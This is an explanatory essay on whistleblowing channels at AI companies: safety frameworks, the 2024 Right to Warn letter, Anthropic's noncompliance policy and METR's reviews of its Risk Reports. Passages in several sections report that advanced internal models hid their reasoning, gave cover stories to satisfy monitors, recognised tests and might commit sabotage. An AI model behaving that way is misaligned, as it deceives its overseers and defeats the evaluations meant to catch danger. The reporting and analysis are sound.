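# Reporting dangerous but permitted conduct at AI companies

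## Reports of broken rules and judgments of danger

A reporting policy, often called a whistleblowing policy, is an employer's written procedure for people who want to report wrongdoing or danger at work. Companies in banking, manufacturing and consumer goods have used these policies for years, mostly to catch fraud, harassment and breaches of regulation, and the developers of the most advanced AI systems have adopted them too. The familiar cases all involve someone breaking a rule. But an engineer at an AI company may accept that the company is obeying the law and following its own safety rules, and still believe that it is about to do something very dangerous. A policy designed to catch rule-breaking may not cover that concern.

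### How a reporting policy works

Two non-profits track these policies at AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) advises and supports insiders who want to raise concerns, and campaigns for AI companies to publish their policies. The Future of Life Institute works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI, and publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades developers on their safety practices.

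A policy has to settle what people may report. This is the reportable matter (lawyers say material scope), and a good deal hangs on it, since nobody may have a duty to answer a complaint that falls outside it. The policy also has to settle who may report. In a 2025 survey of developers, the Future of Life Institute offered six groups to choose from, running from current employees through contractors and academic partners to suppliers and people who help a whistleblower. The width of that circle matters in AI because outside organisations do some of the safety testing. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting legislation, want the law to cover those organisations and their staff too. (Koch runs AIWI.)

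Reports go to a manager, the compliance or legal department, an anonymous hotline, sometimes a board member, or a government authority outside the company, and an investigation follows. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which has a separate track for AI safety concerns, a misconduct investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved to determine whether "a legal or policy violation occurred".

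The last element is protection from retaliation, meaning any punishment for making the report, including dismissal and exclusion from meetings. The reporter generally needs only a reasonable belief, one that a sensible person with the same information could have held, even if it turns out to be wrong.

A company's promise not to retaliate gives weaker protection than a statute, though. AIWI warns that in the United States an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless it explicitly grants one and the employment contract does not take it back. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure is hard to use as a measure of risk, because most people try their employer first and would therefore make up most of the cases even if reporting externally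 were just as dangerous. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call to developers, three quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first raised the matter at work.

### Why a broken rule is easier to investigate

A violation report is a report that someone has broken a law, a company policy or the company's published safety rules. A risk judgment is an employee's view that some conduct is dangerous, whether or not it breaks any rule. The Future of Life Institute made this distinction when it surveyed developers about what their policies cover. It listed breaches of law and of a company's safety framework separately from credible safety concerns that "may not violate specific policies".

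An investigator can check a report of a broken rule by comparing the written rule with what happened. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its first year under its own safety rules and disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Anyone who knows the deadline and the completion date can confirm that the tests were late. Anthropic judged that this lapse, like the few others it found, had posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay.

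Now suppose the tests had been on time, but an employee thought they were bad tests. No document can settle whether the employee is right. The investigator would have to decide how capable the model is and how much harm that could do, and the company's best-informed experts may themselves disagree. Often nobody disputes the facts, so a compliance officer trained to establish facts has little to add, and it is hard to say what would resolve the case.

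There are decent reasons for treating the two kinds of report differently. Researchers often disagree about risk, and a company that formally investigated every disagreement would have little time for other work. A violation report also usually accuses someone, who deserves to know which rule they allegedly broke. But how easy a complaint is to check has little to do with how serious it is. A system that works best on checkable complaints will handle the three-day delay much better than the bad test.

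The law also often favors reports of broken rules. Ganz and Koch point out that whistleblower statutes tend to protect disclosures of violations of law, which often leaves out dangerous conduct that no law prohibits. This gap is wide because legislators have not yet addressed many of the risks of AI. Some statutes narrow it with a danger standard, which protects reports of a serious danger to health or safety even if no law was broken, and California's SB 53 has a catastrophic risk clause.

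### Safety frameworks and what they leave open

An AI company writes much of the text that an investigator could hold against it. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks, but the developers still write them.

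A typical framework pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. A threshold describes something a model might become able to do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company tests whether its models have reached each threshold. If a model has, the matching safeguards should be in place, such as filters on dangerous answers or tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

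A company can keep to all of this and still do something dangerous, in at least three ways.

The framework may leave the risk out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for the automation of research. Anthropic says in it that the policy is "not designed to be comprehensive". Williams and Freund report that the company removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company gave no explanation, and they guess that it had come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, kept a threshold for hacking. In September 2026 it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that only trusted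 testers would at first get its strongest capabilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic does not necessarily ignore hacking, since it also has a usage policy and separate documents for its legal obligations. But an Anthropic employee who thought a model's hacking ability too dangerous to release would find no threshold for it in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

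In other cases the framework covers the risk, but the threshold or the test is too weak. A model passes a test for dangerous capabilities by failing to do the dangerous thing, so the test is easy to pass if testers don't work to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2024 review that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities was low.

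Newer models have made the problem harder. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted in the same notice that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it also published a separate report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) adds that the company's models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it.

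The company can also change the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that language, and four more revisions followed by July. The last clarified that a dramatic speed-up from AI tools would not cross the threshold for automated AI research if other factors slowed the work enough to keep overall progress level. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in governing the company, and Anthropic publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect.

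Anthropic had serious reasons for the February rewrite. A developer that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. The old rules also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They note that the old commitment had an escape clause and that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But the merits of the change hardly matter to someone deciding whether to make a report. On 23 February, an employee who thought Anthropic was pressing ahead at an unacceptable level of risk could cite a sentence in the policy, despite its loopholes, but two days later the same evidence would support only a judgment about risk.

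### The evaluation lead

In a hypothetical case, an evaluation lead at an AI company is in charge of the tests that the company's safety framework requires before a release. The new model stays below every threshold, but the lead believes it passed only because the tests were too weak. Perhaps the testers gave it too few attempts and too little time, and some of its output suggested that it had detected it was being tested. Nobody has falsified or hidden a result. The responsible executives have read the results, heard the lead's objection and approved the release, which is lawful and within the framework.

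The lead may be wrong. A weak test can still give the right answer, and an equally informed colleague may think the margin is large enough. But if the lead is right, the company is about to release a dangerous model even though it has completed the required paperwork.

The lead could try to report the worry as a violation. Anthropic, for example, promises in its framework to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. An employee might argue, through the company's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that feeble tests break this promise. But under the same framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Once they have accepted the tests, the lead is disputing a decision they had the authority to make. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year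 would not obviously help, because it covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not the substance of its decisions. Anthropic also plans for outside experts to examine the reasoning in its risk reports, which would come much closer to the lead's complaint, but it has committed to this only in narrow circumstances or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it.

Another problem is that the lead's job is to find fault with tests. American states do not consistently protect "duty speech", the lawyers' term for speech that is part of someone's work. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer could say someone whose job includes such speech was merely doing the job. By that argument, the lead's report was not a protected disclosure, the kind of report for which the law forbids punishment. A colleague from another team who happened to find the same weakness might have a stronger claim.

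### The doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026

Real employees have voiced worries close to the lead's. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers with first-hand knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

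Unnamed sources and the word "many" don't establish how common these doubts are. The sources mainly described to Mills danger and a loss of confidence in the people making the decisions, which no investigator could check against a rulebook. They also said that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or giving a cover story to satisfy human monitors. This matters directly to the evaluation lead, because a tester who relies on reading that reasoning may learn less from a clean result than the score suggests.

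In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). For now, employees who doubted that those models were fit for release have got much of what they wanted. The Responsible Scaling Policy allows Anthropic to pause releases whenever it sees fit and, in most circumstances, to resume them. An employee who thought the pause had ended too soon, or who objected to how Anthropic was using the unreleased models internally, might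 well have no rule to cite.

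## The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and later employee appeals

More than two years earlier, AI company employees had asked for a way to report such worries. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a letter asking for the freedom to warn about risks as well as crimes. The letter came out less than two weeks after OpenAI had backed down in a dispute over what its former staff were allowed to say.

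### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which employees earned, or "vested", by staying for a set time. People normally keep vested equity when they leave, but under the terms OpenAI's staff had accepted on joining, they could lose it unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. This requirement attracted little attention because a general release is usually just a waiver of legal claims. The document OpenAI gave departing staff went much further. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a description by Kelsey Piper, who reported the story for Vox. She wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting it existed would violate it.

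OpenAI had another source of leverage. Its shares did not trade publicly, so former staff depended on sales that the company organised and could exclude them from. When some of them objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from the sales instead.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He later estimated that the equity at stake was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so although he could call OpenAI reckless, he could not publish the internal evidence.

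After Piper's first report, in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Leaked documents soon showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, but he and the other executives had the opportunity to.

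On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Under those terms, Kokotajlo would keep his equity. Quartz reported that the company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual. (A mutual clause also stops the company from disparaging the employee.) OpenAI did not mention access to share sales in the message.

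### What the letter asked for

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

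The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements let employees take their concerns only to the company, which may be the source of the problem. The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because these concentrate on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked companies to commit to four principles:

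1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise these concerns with the same recipients or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
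4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The "Right to Warn" letter does not define "risk-related concerns". A concern need not involve a broken law or policy, or meet a minimum level of harm. An evaluation lead's belief that a model passed only because the tests were weak would easily qualify.

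Many people could raise a risk-related concern under the letter, because its list of risks runs from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction. An engineer who fears that a model could help build a biological weapon has such a concern, and so does a colleague who thinks that the chatbot gives slanted answers about taxes. A company could easily promise not to punish either of them, but investigating every concern of this breadth would take much more work. The four principles do not oblige a recipient to investigate, reply or give reasons for doing nothing.

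The choice of recipients also matters because each can do something the others can't. A board can stop a release, but the signatories doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight. A regulator is more independent of the company, but it can do little about a lawful release unless the law gives it powers over dangerous ones. Independent experts might be best at judging whether a test was too weak, but the signatories named no organisation for this role, and the experts would have no authority to make the company repeat the test.

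The letter treats voicing an opinion in public differently from disclosing the confidential evidence behind it. The evaluation lead could say publicly at any time that the tests were inadequate, as long as trade secrets were protected, but could release confidential test results only after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should start with an anonymous process once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go public until then.

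It is unclear who would decide that a process was inadequate or had failed. Suppose the board listens carefully to the lead, disagrees and approves the release. The directors would think the process had worked, but the lead might think it had failed badly. This is less of a problem for violation reports, since an outsider can check those against the written rule.

### The replies, and the problem of confidential information

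OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. It pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee led by members of its board. Employees could raise concerns through both, but both were internal, and the signatories had also asked for a way to raise concerns with regulators and independent experts.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for calling the company reckless without offering many details. The letter doesn't show how bad things were at OpenAI, but its signatories were asking for permission to supply those details. Hammond, a computer scientist who directs a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, thought the focus on legal protection came at the expense of the ethical and social effects of AI.

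A more serious objection is that AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. An account of how a model helped with a dangerous pathogen, or a description of a gap in the security around a model's weights, could help an attacker. Rivals would also welcome technical details. And if safety staff could publish confidential material whenever they judged it necessary, managers might stop telling them things, which would make safety work harder.

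In the Right to Warn letter, the signatories agreed that people reporting risks should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and they offered to use other channels first if companies built adequate ones. That seems a fair bargain. A company can make leaks less likely by creating a process its employees trust.

The bargain works less well when the information is itself dangerous. Publishing a pathogen protocol is just as dangerous after a board has ignored a complaint about it. The duty to avoid unnecessary disclosure may cover this case, since an employee can usually warn that a model provides such protocols without publishing one. But the fourth principle leaves that judgment to the employee, which is unlikely to reassure the letter's critics.

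### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a much larger group of employees appealed to the government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

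In a single sentence, which SmarterX reprinted, the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for slowing development if that ever became necessary.

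OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Anthropic also backed it. Their support made it much safer to sign than the 2024 letter, which OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

*Pacing the Frontier* would not directly help the evaluation lead, because it provides nobody to tell about a weak test and no protection for doing so. But it addresses a danger that might remain even with better reporting. A board might fully agree with the lead's warning and still release the model because the directors expect a less careful rival to release a similar one the following month. An agreement that also slowed the rival could change their decision, but another report from the lead probably wouldn't.

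### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

The most widely read employee warning of 2026 was also about the race between companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced it on the social network X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities.) Huamani reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

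Coxon had not reported a violation, although news outlets called him a whistleblower. In an interview with Mills (2026), published as *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He was also troubled that models could now detect when someone was testing them. His concerns were judgments about risk, and largely predictions. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, which limits how much weight to give his account of the company, although he had been in the industry much longer.

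Anthropic did not immediately respond to Huamani's request for comment, but some of its employees responded to Coxon publicly. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making it reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, also confirmed some of Coxon's claims.

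According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, then said that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but he set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. An investigator would have had little to do here, because Amodei accepted most of the warning and differed with Coxon on whether Anthropic should continue.

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that he said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that the companies had a startup mindset of moving fast and fixing things later. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta told the hearing that they were focused on safety. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to put a number on the risk of catastrophe, OpenAI's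 Morgan Dwyer declined and said that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. An employee who doubted that OpenAI had such a case would also be making a judgment about risk.

Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. She was also sponsoring a bill to give them a share of any fines or penalties resulting from the violations they reported (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Coxon had reported no violation, so the bill would not have paid him for his warning.

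### What companies had adopted by late 2026

Companies had moved furthest on non-disparagement, the subject of the first principle. OpenAI made its main concessions before the letter appeared. Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses into some departing employees' agreements, and in July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI when he publicly accused it of gambling with people's lives. But he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested, and the principle protects only vested benefits, so a company could keep this promise and still make an early resignation very expensive.

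The anonymous process that the second principle called for partly exists. OpenAI has a separate track for AI safety concerns, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting some catastrophic dangers. Both help people who want to report a judgment about risk. But the signatories also wanted a route to independent experts that former employees could use, and that remained mostly a proposal.

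A culture of open criticism, the aim of the third principle, is harder to measure. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with a colleague who had just condemned their employer, which is better evidence of such a culture than a written policy. But both were senior, and their chief executive took much the same view within days. At OpenAI, a 2026 dispute over dismissals and unheeded warnings gave staff reason to be cautious. The insiders at both companies who described their doubts to Axios that November spoke anonymously.

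No leading developer appears to have accepted the fourth principle, on publishing confidential information after other processes fail. SB 53 protects reports to certain authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to the public. If a board heard an evaluation lead's concerns and approved the release anyway, the lead could perhaps say publicly that the tests were too weak, but could still be fired and sued for publishing the results to prove it.

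## Anthropic's channel for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

An evaluation lead who did not want to go public would probably start with the channels inside the company. Anthropic has published the rules for one of them, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy. This channel looks fairly good for reporting breaches of the RSP, but a weak test that the lead wants to report may not be a breach.

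### How a report moves through the company

An employee who is unsure whether something counts as a breach can begin with an informal inquiry. Anthropic added this step in a revision that it gave to staff in February 2026 and posted on its website on 24 March. The revision also added more reporting channels and made changes to match the new version 3.0 of the framework. Anthropic had announced no further revision by the end of April.

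Employees can make formal reports under their own names or anonymously. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a first reading of the version Anthropic published that December, anonymous reports go through an outside tool called NAVEX. Under that version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they were about the officer's own conduct. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, gives staff more choice by letting them go to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. It also requires that a board member be among the recipients of any report about the officer's conduct.

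That choice matters because the officer also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, oversees how the company carries out the framework, and decides what it means where it is unclear. A report that a release broke the rules will often concern a decision the officer approved, perhaps based on the officer's own reading of the rule. It would be sensible to treat this as a report about the officer's conduct and bring in a board member, but Anthropic doesn't explicitly state that in the framework.

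Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct the problem if the report proves right, and document what it found. Every quarter it updates the board on the reports it has received, including those it could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company will notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. These terms are useful because an executive who dismisses a complaint can't hide it from the board, at least if everyone follows the procedure.

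Anthropic also promises to protect reporters from retaliation. AIWI noticed that the December version of the policy described raising these concerns internally as legally protected, and wanted to know which law applied. This matters because Anthropic adopted the framework voluntarily, so breaking it is not necessarily illegal, and a reporter whom no statute covers can rely only on the company's promise. AIWI was also unsure how far the policy covered people outside the company. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, but research partners and organisations that evaluate its models seemed able to use the channel too.

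All the recipients that Anthropic lists in the framework work for the company or sit on its board. For people who want to take a concern outside, it promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. ### The word "only" and the unpublished policy

Anthropic explicitly limits the channel to concerns about noncompliance with the framework. Staff may report *potential* noncompliance, so an employee can be mistaken about what happened or whether it amounts to a breach. But the employee must allege a breach, so they can't use the channel to report only that a release is too dangerous.

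For other concerns, Anthropic refers staff to a broader Safety and Compliance Reporting policy. Judging by its name, this policy could cover dangers that no rule addresses, but Anthropic had not published its broader policies when AIWI wrote, and does not appear to have published this one since. AIWI understood the unpublished policies to deal with violations of law and with misconduct unrelated to the framework. If that is all they cover, they would not help the evaluation lead. Anthropic also mentions a "Whistleblowing and Anti-retaliation Policy" on a page about its voluntary commitments, but it is unclear whether this is the same policy under another name.

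Outsiders can't tell from the published policies whether Anthropic has an official channel for concerns based purely on a judgment about risk. Staff can presumably read the broader policy, but job candidates can't, and neither can legislators working out what the law needs to add.

### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

A report has to allege a breach of the framework, so Anthropic changes what its staff can report whenever it changes its commitments. It changed many of them in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The framework now has two lists for each capability threshold. One contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

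The duty to write an affirmative case is one of the commitments that moved. Under the old rules, a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write a document identifying the most pressing risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explaining how it had dealt with them.

Suppose that in January 2026 a researcher at Anthropic became convinced that an internal model could do that entry-level job, and found that nobody had written an affirmative case. The researcher could have reported potential noncompliance. An investigator could quickly have checked whether the document existed, but would have found it much harder to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic might well have rejected the report on that ground, but it would at least have had to look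 into the question.

In March the researcher would have had no such breach to report, even with the same model and evidence, because Anthropic had dropped the entry-level threshold. According to Williams and Freund, the single threshold that replaced it corresponds to the old AI R&D-5, a much higher threshold at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Even at that level, Anthropic no longer commits to making an affirmative case. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control, and its own reports may include some of that analysis. Anthropic also no longer commits to RAND Security Level 4, which is protection good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, and instead recommends it to the industry.

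Anthropic also promised in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels". Anyone investigating a breach of that promise would have had to assess the risk itself.

The rewrite dropped some of Anthropic's promises about how safe it will be, but it also added duties to disclose risks, and an employee could report a breach of any of these. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. Under the July version, it must also share the complete report with at least 200 employees and disclose any redactions in the public one.

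Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, works in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It had moderate confidence of succeeding by its deadline of 1 January 2027, and it met the goal in October 2026. Missing the deadline would not in itself have been a breach, because Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments". But Anthropic does promise to report whether it meets them, so an employee could have reported an attempt to hide a failure.

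Some of the industry recommendations can become binding. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automating research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. An employee could report a failure to delay. But the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, and an employee would find it hard to prove what the company believes.

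### Whether METR's criticism would count as noncompliance

An October 2026 review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, is a good test of the channel because METR reached the sort of conclusion that a worried employee might reach. METR examined the part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that covers misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, points out that the previous rating was "very low".

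In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

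An Anthropic employee who held the same view would naturally look for a breach of the framework's requirements for misaligned systems. There Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The employee might say that a report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment contains no strong argument. But Anthropic allows early arguments to be simple and to rely heavily on the limits of what models can do, and METR's reviewers drew most of their reassurance from those limits.

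This is one of the recommendations. Anthropic itself commits to describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It also expects to meet the industry standard but doesn't guarantee that it will. Anthropic organised the misalignment section of the August report around eight claims, including that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Even if a reader finds the evidence for that claim thin, Anthropic has kept its promise to set out its reasoning.

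The employee would have a stronger case for a report about the monitoring. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR's reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic promises that it intends its Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", and that it will either keep to the safeguards it describes or report noteworthy departures. So an employee would have something to report if they knew that the monitoring did not match its description, but not if they accepted the description and simply thought that kind of monitoring was too weak.

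The same Risk Report contains a case that fits the channel much better. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests and answers. Under its current framework, Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers against chemical and biological weapons that are at least as robust as its original ones. An engineer who noticed a similar gap today could cite that commitment in a report, and Anthropic would have to investigate whether or not the gap turned out to be a breach.

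METR published another review in November 2026, after getting extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold. That sounds more like a matter of compliance, since an employee who agreed could point to a specific threshold that had been crossed, but the framework leaves that decision to Anthropic, which considers its threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. If the company has looked at the evidence in good faith and determined that they don't, an employee who reads the evidence differently is disputing the company's judgment.

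An employee who agreed with the October reviewers' central criticism would therefore probably have no noncompliance to report. The criticism concerns the quality of the reasoning, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what quality is sufficient.

### Feedback on Risk Reports

That employee can also comment on Anthropic's Risk Reports. Before approving a report, Anthropic asks for internal feedback on weaknesses in its methods and gaps in its analysis. The comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the report. After they approve the report, they must promptly send it, the comments and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to request an outside review of all or part of a report, and a good memo about weak tests might persuade the trustees to do so.

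This process covers the kind of concern that the noncompliance channel excludes, but in the framework Anthropic makes far fewer promises about the process.

| | Noncompliance report | Feedback on a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| What it can be about | A potential breach of the framework | Weak methods, gaps in the analysis, missing evidence |
| Who receives it | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a board member too if it concerns the officer | The chief executive and the officer, then the board and the Trust |
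| What the company must do | Investigate promptly, correct a substantiated problem, record its findings | Pass it on; the company may use it to improve the report |
| Anonymity | Promised | Not mentioned |
| Protection from retaliation | Promised | Not mentioned |

The timing is also awkward, because the board and the Trust normally see the feedback only after the executives have decided. The exception is a decision that rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, which the board and the Trust must approve themselves. Risk Reports also come out only every few months, whereas the evaluation lead is worried about a particular release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it sets out this feedback procedure only for Risk Reports.

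Criticism can still have an effect when nobody has shown that Anthropic broke a rule. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous Risk Report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. But METR had advantages that an employee lacks, because it could publish its opinion and did not work for Anthropic.

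### The case for a narrow channel

Anthropic can commit to investigating every noncompliance report, and to acting on those that prove correct, partly because the category is small. If the channel also accepted every serious worry about risk, the company would have to decide what it means to "substantiate" a prediction, and it might end up promising less to everyone. The narrow scope also helps the board, since directors can learn something definite from a quarterly count of substantiated breaches but would struggle to interpret one that included substantiated disagreements.

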